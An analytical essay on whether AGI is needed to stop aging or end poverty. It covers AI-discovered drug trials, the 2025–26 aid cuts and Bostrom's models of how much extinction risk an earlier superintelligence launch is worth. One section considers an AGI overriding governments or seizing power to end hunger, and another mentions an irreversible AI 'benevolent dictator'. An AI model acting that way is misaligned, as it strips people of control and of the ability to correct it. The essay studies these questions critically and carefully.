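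The drug-development writer Ruxandra Teslo points out in Transformer that a better chance of success doesn't shorten a trial. But it can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If researchers test drugs one after another, for six years each, and one in ten works, they will wait 60 years on average for a success. If AI chose so well that half worked, they would wait 12. Companies already shorten the wait by testing many drugs at once, but money and the supply of patients limit how many they can test. Needing fewer trials is probably the best reason to expect AGI to save decades even if each trial takes as long as before.

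*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies improved chatbots quickly because users could judge an answer in seconds, while a treatment's side effects may take decades to appear in people. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could run trillions of experiments on tissue in tiny devices and learn quickly from short-lived animals. Some zebrafish, for example, develop cancer within two to four weeks. The author called this wildly speculative. Such experiments would be fast, but researchers can already do fast experiments on mice, and by Javorsky's figures 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in people. More experiments on animals would help only if AI also learned which results carry over to people.

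The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Javorsky calls validating biomarkers the "highest-leverage technical problem in medicine", which is very close to Amodei's view. Both also want regulators to change how they approve drugs. She thinks specialists can do the work with existing AI. David Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, also favours many narrow models trained on specific biological data, according to Fortune (2026). He thinks people are still "like a toddler in the language of biology", with or without AI. That supports his doubts about quick cures, but it is also a reason to want a system that can learn biology faster.

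### What AI-discovered drugs have achieved

Drugs found with the help of AI have now reached patients in trials, which allows a rough check on these arguments. None of the four drugs below is a treatment for aging.

| Drug | Condition | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | 71 | Better lung function at the highest dose after 12 weeks |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | 62 | Safe for a year, but no lasting benefit |
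| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | About 1,800 in two trials | Much clearer skin than with a placebo after 16 weeks |
| Baricitinib | Severe COVID-19 | 1,525 | 8% died within 28 days, against 13% with a placebo |

Rentosertib is the most striking case, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial reported by Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Medicine*, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the margins of error overlapped. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Showing that the drug keeps people alive would require a much larger and longer trial.

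The other cases show why AI's successes are hard to count. Recursion, an American company, used AI to analyse images of cells and picked out REC-994, an existing compound. Early brain scans looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and the company dropped the drug in 2025. Zasocitinib came from a search that relied heavily on software simulating the physics of molecules, so whether AI discovered it depends on the definition. Baricitinib was already an arthritis drug when BenevolentAI suggested it for COVID-19 after searching the medical literature with software. Doctors now use it this way, though Transformer is right that no new drug labelled "AI-discovered" had reached the market by 2026.

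Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at the wider record in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1 safety trials, 21 succeeded, a better rate than usual. Of ten that had finished phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, and companies choose which drugs to call AI-discovered, but the results fit the view that AI has become good at designing safe molecules and is not yet much better than people at predicting which ones will cure a disease. Mahajan, who works at a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer treatments, agrees in *AI After Drug Development* that finding candidate drugs is not the bottleneck.

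### Would more money do it?

Aging research gets far less money than AI. The US National Institute on Aging spends about $4.4 billion a year, but most of that goes to Alzheimer's disease and related conditions. Its division for the basic biology of aging gets roughly $0.4 billion. The National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion. Javorsky compares that with the $540 billion that she says private investors were expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. That is about $62 million an hour, roughly enough to pay for the whole TAME trial, which would cost about $50 million to $75 million.

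The forum post claims that moving the AI money to longevity research would increase its funding at least 100-fold. If we count only public spending on the biology of aging, the increase would be well over 1,000-fold. By one industry count, private investors also put about $8.5 billion into longevity companies in 2024, and including that lowers the increase to about 60-fold. The increase would be large either way, but nobody controls the $540 billion as a single fund. Investors put it into AI because they expect profits, and if they lost faith in AI, they would not necessarily fund aging research instead.

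Governments have a better reason to pay. In *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (2021), Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated that slowing aging enough to add a year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion to Americans, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. These figures measure how much people value extra years in good health, judging by what they give up to avoid risks, not money a government could collect in tax. The one-year figure is about $115,000 per American alive today, which is in line with the values health economists often use.

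Even a tenth of that value would justify far more research. On the original estimate, a $38 billion programme would be worth its cost if it raised the chance of gaining that one year by a tenth of a percentage point. Sinclair has a financial interest in treatments for aging, but the argument doesn't depend on his optimism about any one of them. The argument holds only if extra money raises the chance of success.

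Alzheimer's research is a discouraging precedent. US government spending on it rose from less than $0.5 billion in 2011 to more than $3.5 billion in 2023. Lecanemab, one of the best drugs to appear in those years, slowed decline by 27% in an 18-month trial of 1,795 people. The difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, which many patients and families might not notice. For years, most of the field had focused on one suspected cause, a protein called amyloid, and Javorsky blames this on funders and journals discouraging other ideas. More money can strengthen that kind of consensus as easily as it can support alternatives. But a decade is a short time in medicine, and some of the research funded in those years may still lead to better drugs.

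Money would be most useful for work that researchers already know how to do. It could pay for the TAME trial, a trial of rapamycin in 30,000 people, and decades of blood samples to test biomarkers. None of this needs AGI, and AGI would need much of the same data. But the drugs now ready for large trials would probably add a few years at best. People who are already old would need a treatment that reverses aging to gain much more, and a short trial could show that it works. Nobody knows how to make such a treatment, so a great many better researchers, human or artificial, would help most with this problem.

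## Whether AGI could supply the missing political will

No treatment yet halts aging, but governments could end extreme poverty and most hunger outside war zones for well under 1% of world output a year, and they haven't. Supporters of AGI can therefore agree with critics that the means to do this already exist and still claim that people need AGI in practice, because having the means has not been enough.

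### The argument from failure

The argument runs as follows:

1. People know how to solve the problem and have been able to afford it for decades.
2. They haven't solved it.
3. Without AGI, they won't solve it by some date, such as 2050.
4. With AGI, they will.
5. So people need AGI in practice to solve it by then.

The conclusion depends on two forecasts: that people will keep failing by themselves, and that AGI would change this.

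"For decades" is an exaggeration even for poverty. In 1981 the world had almost three times as many extremely poor people as in 2024 and about a third of the output. Ending extreme poverty would have taken about 2.5% of output, roughly nine times the 2024 share, and governments couldn't yet pay people through mobile phones. Extreme poverty has since become much rarer, so "failure" is a harsh description of what has happened. But the decline has slowed, and many of the remaining poor live under governments that are at war or barely function. One could reasonably predict that many of them will still be poor in 2050.

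### What governments have managed

Governments have sometimes organised large efforts of this kind successfully. The costs below are approximate and cover different things, so they show only the scale of each effort.

| Effort | Period | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | 1967–1980 | $300 million | No natural case since 1977 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Since 1987 | Over $4 billion in aid to poorer countries, plus industry's own costs | Nearly 99% of the listed chemicals phased out |
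| PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV | Since 2003 | Over $100 billion | 25 million lives saved, by the US government's estimate |
| Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme | 2020–2021 | $18 billion | First vaccines authorised within seven months |
| Polio eradication | Since 1988 | Over $20 billion | Wild polio cases down by more than 99%, but not to zero |

Smallpox was killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the campaign despite the Cold War. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection, and the freeze-dried form survived hot weather. The disease caused an obvious rash, so health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it.

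Under the Montreal Protocol, governments first agreed to halve production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, then to end it as companies developed substitutes. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for the change. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned chemical and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

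The figure of 25 million lives saved by PEPFAR comes from the US government, which runs the programme, but independent evidence also points to a large benefit. Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) compared 18 African countries with nine others where PEPFAR concentrated its early work. They estimated that the programme prevented about 740,000 adult deaths between 2004 and 2008.

Under Operation Warp Speed, the American government ordered doses and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It backed several companies, so the program could succeed even if some of them failed. But the effort mainly served Americans. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

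The polio campaign aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000, but wild polio still spreads in Afghanistan and Pakistan, partly for political reasons. The Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination, and gunmen in Pakistan have killed vaccinators. The CIA made parents more suspicious by using a sham vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. Polio is also harder to eradicate than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus spreads unseen, and children need several doses. A better vaccine would make the virus easier to stop, and vaccinators would have to reach each child less often.

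The successful efforts had a working tool, or one that companies could soon produce, and a result that outsiders could check. In most of them, the countries that paid also benefited. Eradicating smallpox let rich countries stop vaccinating their own children, and ozone loss threatened everyone. PEPFAR is the exception, because Americans paid year after year to treat people abroad. Ending hunger or extreme poverty with foreign money would be much more like PEPFAR than smallpox eradication, which is a reason to worry about how long the money would last.

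### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025 to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly fall on record, according to OECD (2026). In June 2026, OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecast a further fall of 6.9% that year and put health aid in 2026 at 29% to 46% below its 2024 level. Aid would have risen by 1.4% if donors had kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, so shrinking economies did not force the cuts.

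The United States made most of the cuts and dissolved USAID, its main aid agency. The Center for Global Development (2025) estimated the deaths by dividing the money cut by the cost of saving a life, which it put at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. Spending on health aid was $3.1 billion lower in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 900,000 deaths, and humanitarian cuts bring the total to about a million. Comparing with 2023 instead halves the total. Researchers at Boston University estimated 780,000 deaths in the first year, according to Common Dreams' *'I Will Take Him to Where the Graves Are'*.

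*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) used data from 133 countries and found that death rates were 15% lower at the highest levels of USAID funding, after adjusting for differences such as income and sanitation. It also projected the effects of ending nearly all of that funding. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* (Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to cuts in aid from all donors to 59 poorer countries. A third study covered 93 countries. *Financing the transition* cites its estimate for mild cuts, and CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports its estimate for severe cuts.

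| Estimate | Cuts covered | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development | US health and humanitarian spending in 2025 | 0.5 to 1 million |
| Boston University | US aid, first year | 0.78 million |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | Near-total end of USAID, to 2030 | 14.1 million (8.5 to 19.7 million) |
| Barreix Sibils and colleagues | Current cuts by all donors, to 2030 | 7.9 million |
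| 93-country study, mild cuts | All donors, to 2030 | 9.4 million (6.2 to 12.6 million) |
| 93-country study, severe cuts | All donors, to 2030 | About 23 million |

Critics have attacked the 14 million figure. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calls the study behind it "statistical nonsense". The study also credits USAID with preventing 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. In The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million*, a professor named Brown objects that this is more than the entire worldwide fall in mortality over those years.

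That estimate for the past, which works out to 4.4 million deaths prevented a year, does look too high. Based on the Center for Global Development's estimates of the cost per life saved, recent US spending of $9.5 billion on health and $9.9 billion on humanitarian aid would save about 3.3 million lives a year, and earlier budgets were smaller. The forecast of about 2.3 million deaths a year is less extreme. Its main weakness is that it assumes USAID's funding would disappear almost completely, when Congress seemed likely to preserve much of the health and humanitarian budget.

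The statistics are also fragile. The forum post *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* describes a simplified version of the analysis in which the link between aid and lower mortality was too weak to distinguish from chance under some reasonable choices of method. Commenters replied that the simplified version omitted all the study's control variables and used only total deaths, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

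Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development sensibly says in Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* that the precise numbers should be treated with caution, but that large numbers of people will die. Associated Press reporters have documented deaths caused by the cuts in several countries, including Nepal, Myanmar and Somalia, according to Business Day's *What to know about USAID* (2026). The US government denies that anyone has died because of the cuts. An exact count may never exist, partly because many of the workers who recorded deaths lost their jobs in the cuts.

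The cuts are good evidence for the forecast that people will keep failing, at least where one country's voters have to pay for another's needs. Other governments replaced only part of the money. Nigeria's lawmakers, for example, quickly added $200 million to the health budget, but American health aid may have fallen by about $500 million. Still, USAID had paid for this work for decades without AGI, so the cuts don't show that people can't sustain it.

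### Making solutions that need less will

AGI might get around weak political will by making solutions cheap enough for people to buy on their own. Mobile phones spread across Africa this way. Tavneet Suri and William Jack (2016) estimated that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. M-Pesa didn't need continued donor funding, but people with nothing to sell and no relatives to send them money gained less from it.

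HIV drugs have become very cheap, but someone still has to pay for them and a clinic has to hand them out. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, so treating 20 million people would have cost over $200 billion a year. In South Sudan it recently cost less than 12 cents a day, or about $44 a year. At that price, the drugs for 20 million people would cost under $1 billion a year. Competition from makers of generic drugs caused much of the drop. Yet Margret Jokudu, a health worker in South Sudan, told a journalist that many children in her care died after the American cuts because they could no longer get the medicine, Common Dreams reports.

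Better technology can also simplify delivery. Current malaria vaccines require several doses, and Amodei points out that a single-dose vaccine would make a campaign much easier. He also suggests attacking the mosquitoes, which would require a few central decisions instead of treating millions of people one by one.

One method is a gene drive. A parent normally passes a particular copy of a gene to half of its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of them inherit it. If a share *q* of the population's gene copies carry a perfect drive that does the mosquitoes no harm, the share in the next generation, *q*′, follows from

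1 − *q*′ = (1 − *q*)²

The drive goes from 1% to more than 99% in nine generations, which takes mosquitoes less than a year. Real drives would spread more slowly, because mosquitoes live in scattered populations and a drive that makes females sterile reduces the number of its carriers. Kyros Kyrou and colleagues (2018) wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 11 generations.

A few central decisions are still political. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's military government stopped a project that was working towards gene drives, days after the project had released modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. If a government released a drive, mosquitoes could carry it into countries that had never agreed to it. AGI could design a safer drive, or one that stops spreading after a while, but people would still have to decide whether to use it.

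People can also refuse a cheap and effective treatment. The health research group KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths from COVID-19 between June 2021 and March 2022, when adults could get the vaccine free. Amodei worries about people opting out of AI's benefits in the same way. He thinks it would be wrong to force them, and hopes that AI can help people understand the science.

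### When leaders ignore good advice

AGI could advise governments, and good advice sometimes changes what they do. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the letters were cheap and brought in money, so the mayors had good reason to send them.

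Leaders listen less when advice threatens their plans. A reader of Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, pointed out that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had plenty of evidence that their policy in Vietnam was failing. Another reader replied that an AGI with no career to protect could at least tell generals the truth. That would help an organisation whose staff are afraid to speak, but not much if the leader already knew the truth and didn't want to act on it.

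Some disagreements would also remain even if everyone accepted the facts. Suppose a minister can spend $100 million either on saving 10,000 children from severe malnutrition or on bringing electricity to 200,000 people. An AGI might estimate both results perfectly. The minister should choose the children if saving one child matters more than connecting 20 people, but whether it does can't be calculated from the data. Farrell and Shalizi argue that government is full of such choices, and quote the computer scientist Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Most people would find this example easy, though, and many would say the same about feeding a starving family. The objection that AGI can't settle such choices is stronger when two groups with similar needs compete for the same money.

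Corruption is a more practical target for AI. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages and found that telling officials that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. AGI could make audits very cheap. But someone has to give the auditor the accounts and punish the thieves, which is unlikely if the thieves run the government. Farrell and Shalizi also expect officials to feed misleading documents to any AI that their superiors use to judge them, as Chinese officials have done with economic statistics.

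Expecting AGI to arrive can itself weaken institutions. DOGE, the cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, helped to dismantle USAID. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell recalls asking someone close to DOGE whether the government would miss the expertise it was losing. The person replied, roughly, that it didn't matter because AGI would arrive by late 2026. This is one unnamed person's opinion, and Farrell and Shalizi stress that the cuts had many causes. Even if AGI does arrive, a government that dismisses its staff years before it has a replacement will be less able to help anyone in the meantime.

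*The Intelligence Curse* warns that if AI replaces human workers, governments and companies will depend less on people and so have less reason to look after them. Rich countries could afford to give far more aid in such a world, but they might give a smaller share of their income. Aid fell from 0.34% of donors' national income in 2024 to 0.26% in 2025. If that share fell by two-thirds while incomes tripled, poor countries would receive no more than before.

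### Giving AGI the authority to act

If leaders ignored its advice, AGI could end hunger only if it had the power to move money, food or troops without their agreement. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could weaken this objection to central planning by recording what local people know and processing far more of it.

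Amodei still doubts that AI could plan an economy well, and thinks governments won't and shouldn't hand economic policy over to it even if it could. But he also suggests, very tentatively, that AI systems might decide how to distribute resources among people in the distant future. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) links this to the image of an AI "benevolent dictator". If AI made those decisions and people couldn't reverse them, it would be governing them, even if it did so kindly.

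If AGI only advises politicians, those who refused to act can keep refusing, but if it overrides them, people lose control over decisions they used to make, including the chance to correct mistakes. Governments are also unlikely to grant AGI the power to override them. A parliament that won't spend 0.3% of national income on the world's poorest people has little reason to let a machine do so. AGI could seize that power instead, but few people who want to end hunger support that.

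The dilemma is less severe when people want a result but can't organise themselves to reach it. For about a decade before 1988, the US Congress closed almost no major military bases, because each member defended the bases in their own district or state. Congress then let an independent commission draw up a list of closures that would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Five rounds of this process closed more than 350 bases and smaller sites. Most members wanted the savings, and the process stopped each of them from protecting a local base at everyone else's expense.

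An AGI could draft similar packages for a group of donors, for example by proposing what each should pay towards vaccines or famine relief. Governments would accept or reject the whole package. They could also set rules in advance and let an AI apply them, such as releasing relief money whenever a drought forecast passed an agreed level. In both cases people would choose the goal, cap the spending and set a date for the AI's authority to expire unless they renewed it. A commission of experts could do much of this today, although governments might trust an AGI more if each could inspect it.

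This middle course can help donors who want to act but fear that others won't pay their share. It can't help much when voters don't want to pay, and it can't help a town whose besiegers want it to starve. It also works only if governments can take the authority back, which depends on people keeping control of the AI.

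## How much risk an earlier arrival is worth

If AGI arrived decades sooner, it might save hundreds of millions of lives, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom calculates how high the risk of killing everyone could be before people now alive would do better to wait. His answers are often surprisingly high. They depend mostly on whether stopping aging requires AGI and on his decision to count only the interests of people now alive.

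### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on the heart patient described earlier, who is in danger with or without the operation. He rejects some critics' comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe, while people who never build superintelligence will still die.

The right choice depends on how much risk the patient can bear, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom's models include a counterpart to each of these factors; for example, waiting for a better surgeon corresponds to waiting while researchers make AI safer. He doesn't separate AGI from superintelligence here, because he thinks the argument works however one distinguishes them.

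### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

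If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. In general, launching beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the mortality hazard without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. When the hazard stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard, so *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400.

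| Average remaining life after launch | Highest risk worth taking, same quality of life | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |

The second row describes a superintelligence that improves medicine but leaves aging mostly unsolved. At the same quality of life, that lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 33%. Even 33% is probably too high for most people, because the rule treats a two-thirds chance of 60 years as equal to a certain 40 years. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

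### How long to wait for safer AI

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of ordinary causes.

Suppose the risk is now *p* and falls at a rate *r* a year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by *r* × *p*, which is worth *r* × *p*/*m*₁ years of life per person, and people also get to live through that year whatever happens next. On the other hand, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying before a launch that would have given them (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ more years on average. If people value all future years equally, the gain and the loss balance when

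*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀)

Under this rule, people should wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. With *r* at 10% and Bostrom's lifespans, that means launching with a 19% chance of killing everyone. If the risk started at 50%, safety research would take about nine and a half years to reduce it that far.

Both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch. Bostrom calculates that, with a starting extinction risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because researchers finish most of the safety work quickly. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, he finds that it is best to launch immediately, despite the 50% risk, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety.

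He then adds other assumptions one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions above it.

| Assumption added | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
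| Life becomes twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are mildly averse to risk | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. It changes these waits only a little but greatly affects the choice between now and never. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

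Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion, which he takes from health economics research, is small. It implies that doubling a person's years makes their life about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for twice as much life. Most people would probably refuse that too, so the best waits for them would be longer.

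### The young, the old and the poor

Bostrom's constant 2.5% hazard overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It implies about 200 million deaths a year in today's population, more than three times the actual 62 million. Real hazards are much lower for the young and higher for the old. The waiting rule still works if *m*₀ is a person's hazard at the time of launch. The table below uses the Gompertz pattern from the discussion of aging, with a 1% hazard at 60 that doubles every eight years. The AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

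| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 years | 2% |
| 40 | 14 years | 5% |
| 60 | 5 years | 12% |
| 80 | None | 20% |

If the death rate were the same at every age, everyone would launch AGI within months. With realistic death rates, only people who are already old should want to launch that soon. A launch date that suits an 80-year-old would expose a 20-year-old to ten times as much risk as they should accept.

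Bostrom recognises this conflict of interest. He adds that poor or miserable people also have reason to want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that if governments give extra weight to the worst off, they have a reason to move faster. But poor people gain only if the benefits reach them.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 and that later years add little. That view would justify waiting much longer for superintelligence, because a young person would otherwise risk a normal lifespan for extra years that hardly count. He rejects it, arguing that people dislike the illnesses of old age, which a superintelligence might cure, more than old age itself. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom valued their remaining time even in poor health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a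 remaining year to have excellent health.

The forum post *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that older people dominate politics in Western countries, so leaders may have a personal incentive to rush superintelligence.

### A short pause after AGI arrives

Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once they can study AGI itself and use it to help, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that.

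At those rates, a risk of 20% falls to 10.5% in the first 16 months, but only to 8% over the following five years. The best pause is therefore about 16 months, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. If AGI is still five years away and people can bring it forward, the best course in Bostrom's model is to build it at once and then pause for 16 months.

Safety tests would help people decide how long to pause. Bostrom models tests that dangerous systems usually fail and safer ones usually pass. In one scenario, using them lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, good results allow an earlier launch. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

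The advice to hurry first is much less secure than the advice to pause. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research would improve after AGI arrived, and Bostrom's rates are assumptions. If the improvement didn't come, people would have given up years of preparation and got a dangerous system sooner. They might also be unable to pause, because a leading company can safely stop only while its lead lasts, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months.

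He thinks governments could pause for longer, but worries they might move the work into secret military projects or turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. An international ban would need strict enforcement, which could become oppressive. Researchers might also keep improving chips and methods during a pause, so progress would be dangerously sudden when the pause ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but most of them apply to a badly run pause of any length, including the short one he favours.

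### What people die of

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day includes every cause. The table divides these deaths by cause, using rounded numbers mainly from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates causes of death in every country. The number for war is the Uppsala program's count for 2025.

| Cause | Deaths a day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, stroke and other circulatory disease | 53,000 | 31% |
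| Cancer | 28,000 | 17% |
| Other chronic disease, such as dementia, diabetes and lung disease | 45,000 | 26% |
| Infections, childbirth and conditions of newborn babies | 31,000 | 18% |
| Accidents, suicide and murder | 12,000 | 7% |
| War | 700 | 0.4% |
| Lack of food as the direct cause | 600 | 0.4% |

Chronic diseases cause about three-quarters of deaths but kill few young adults. Aging also makes infections and falls more dangerous. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 16,000 people would die each day instead of 170,000.

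Hunger kills many more people than the last row shows, because underfed children often die of infections that others survive. The World Health Organization links nearly half of deaths among children under five to undernutrition, which comes to roughly 6,000 a day. War also kills indirectly, through hunger and disease. If ending hunger and war prevented 8,500 deaths a day, or 5% of the total, *m*₀ in Bostrom's model would fall from 2.5% to just under 2.4%, and the risk at which to stop waiting would fall only from 19.4% to 18.6%.

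Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give hunger more weight, because so many of its victims are small children. But food, vaccines and basic medical care could save most of those children now. The argument for accepting a large risk to get AGI sooner therefore depends almost entirely on aging and the diseases that come with it.

### If aging doesn't need AGI

If medicine could lower death rates without AGI, fewer people would die because of the wait. The next table applies the waiting rule at three levels of *m*₀, with *m*₁ kept at 1/1,400 and the AI risk again assumed to fall at 10% a year.

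| Death rate without AGI | Average remaining life | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 40 years | 19% | 9 years |
| 1.25% a year | 80 years | 10% | 16 years |
| 0.25% a year | 400 years | 1.7% | 34 years |

A tenfold fall in the death rate cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 11. If ordinary medicine brought the rate down to 1/1,400, the rule would put the acceptable risk at zero, because a superintelligence would add no years of life.

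Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. They might then reasonably put off AGI for 50 years, since about as many people would die during that wait as now die in less than ten years.

His detailed models respond less strongly. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, cutting the death rate to 1/1,400 lengthens the best pause from 16 months to 6.3 years. It rises to 14.9 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Someone who expects a better life after AGI and cares less about later years has a reason to hurry even when hardly anyone is dying.

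Some readers complained that Bostrom treats a medical breakthrough as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Its likelihood has a large effect even if the only choice is between launching AGI now and never launching it. Suppose the average person has a 10% chance of living 1,400 more years through medicine developed without AGI. Never launching then gives people an average of 176 more years instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk from launching falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the highest acceptable risk falls to 49%.

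Bostrom agreed in reply that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. But no treatment has been proven yet, so a high estimate of the chances of success would need strong reasons. Public spending on the biology of aging could still help people live longer, and any success would give them more time to make AGI safe.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

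On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people now alive. On the impersonal view, people who will exist only if humanity survives also count, so extinction is much worse. Bostrom examined the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and argued that the galaxies within reach could support so many happy people that every second of delay in settling them wastes a vast number of possible lives.

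His main conclusion, however, was that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a similar claim from 2013, in which Bostrom valued reducing extinction risk by even a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives or more.

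On the impersonal view, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, *m*₀ is 0.1% and *m*₁ is close to zero. With safety improving at 10% a year, the waiting rule then implies that people should wait until the AI risk falls to 1%, compared with 19% on Bostrom's person-affecting assumptions. Reaching 1% from a starting risk of 50% would take about 39 years.

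Under the impersonal view, people now alive might have to give up centuries of life for the sake of people who may never exist, and many people find that unreasonable. The view also gives enormous weight to guesses about the distant future. But someone doesn't have to accept the whole view to think that the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths.

In the simplest example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. A planner who wants to maximise people's welfare should stop using it when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because 10 is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones starts with a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption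 then adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying.

How long the planner should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner uses AI for 40 years. By then people consume about 55 times as much, and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Economists consider both assumptions plausible, so we can't use the model to settle how much risk growth is worth.

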